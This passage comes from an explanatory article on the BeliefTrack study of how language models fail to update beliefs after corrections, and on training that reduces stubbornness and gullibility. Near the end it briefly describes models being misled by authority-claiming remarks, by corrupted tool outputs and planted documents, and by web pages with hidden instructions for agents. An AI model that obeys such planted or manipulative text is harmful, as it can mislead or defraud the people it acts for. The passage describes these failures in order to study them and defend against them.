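| Trained on rules | 6% | 8% | 19% | 20% | 21% | 35% |
| Trained on circuits | 31% | 34% | 42% | 12% | 16% | 16% |

The instructions in the second row told the model to list the valid evidence, ignore everything else, recheck every candidate and restore candidates after a correction. Even so, four of the six failure rates rose slightly. With the same instructions, all six rates fell for the older and smaller Qwen2.5-7B, from 97–99% to 48–95%. Failure rates near 100% suggest that this model often couldn't work out the correct set of candidates in the first place, so they don't measure only how it changes its beliefs.

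For the last two rows, the researchers used reinforcement learning. The reward was the number of candidates in both the model's set and the correct set, divided by the number in either. An answer with both correct candidates and one wrong one gets a reward of two thirds. Training reduced the failure rates by an average of 70.9% across both models, both tasks and all three failures. Scores on general tests of mathematics and knowledge hardly changed.

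Part of the improvement carried over to the other task. Training Qwen3.5-9B on rules alone cut its update failures on circuits from 63% to 21%. Training on circuits helped less with rules, and Qwen2.5-7B still failed 74% of rule updates afterward. Both models also became better at ignoring misleading remarks, though neither saw any in training.

Without training, models failed more often when a correction came long after the original evidence, or when many redundant readings followed the decisive one. Xu and colleagues also asked models to rank the candidates. A candidate that a correction had made possible again often stayed near the bottom of the ranking. In other cases the model ranked a correct candidate first but left it out of its answer, much like the agents that recognized a problem and didn't act on it.

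Adding a fixed pattern to the original model's internal activity also reproduced some of the effect of training. This reduced failures by 46.1% on average, but that figure comes from the same rule examples used to choose the settings. With the same settings, the average reduction on circuits was 19%.

Larger models have the problem too. In a pilot test with misleading remarks, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus made errors in 20% to 47% of 135 cases. However, the researchers trained only models with 7 and 9 billion parameters, and both tasks provide a complete list of possible answers. The tasks also clearly separate evidence from irrelevant remarks, which is rare in real conversations. The researchers warn that a model that filters too much may stop responding to legitimate feedback.

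### Stubbornness and gullibility

Training on BeliefTrack reduced both kinds of error, so reducing one doesn't always increase the other. In signal detection terms, the models became more sensitive to the difference between evidence and other text. Raising a filter's gain, or telling an agent to trust new information more, only shifts the criterion for changing a belief, which helps when the new information is right and does harm when it is wrong.

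Making current models accept new information more readily could be risky. In BeliefTrack, remarks that claimed authority misled models more than flattery or time pressure did. In the 2026 tests of corrupted tools and planted documents, models also often accepted false search results and tool outputs, even over their own correct answers. Web pages with hidden instructions for agents exploit the same readiness to accept the latest text.

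How readily a system should act on contrary evidence depends on which mistake is worse. Let $p$ be the probability, after considering the evidence, that the old belief is wrong. If acting on a wrong old belief costs $C_{\text{keep}}$ and abandoning a correct one costs $C_{\text{drop}}$, the system should act on the new belief when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{drop}}}{C_{\text{keep}} + C_{\text{drop}}}$$

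If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down for nothing, a car should slow down when the chance of a pedestrian exceeds about 0.1%. Suppose an agent receives an email saying that a supplier's bank account has changed. Paying the old account after a real change would cost \$200 in late fees, and paying a fraudster would cost \$10,000. The agent should switch only if it is more than 98% sure the change is real.

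A system may also be able to check its belief. If a \$10 phone call would settle the question, calling is the cheapest choice whenever the probability is between 5% and 99.9%. When a cheap, independent check is available, it matters much less whether the system is stubborn or gullible. The check has to be independent because calling the number in the email would only reach the person who wrote it.

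The harm from each kind of error should affect what a system does, not what it believes. If an engineer sets a very high $Q$ because missed turns are dangerous, the tracker will also report turns that didn't happen, and the car may brake for them. With a well-calibrated belief, the car can use a different threshold for each action. It might slow down at a 5% chance that another car is turning into its lane, and brake hard only at 60%.
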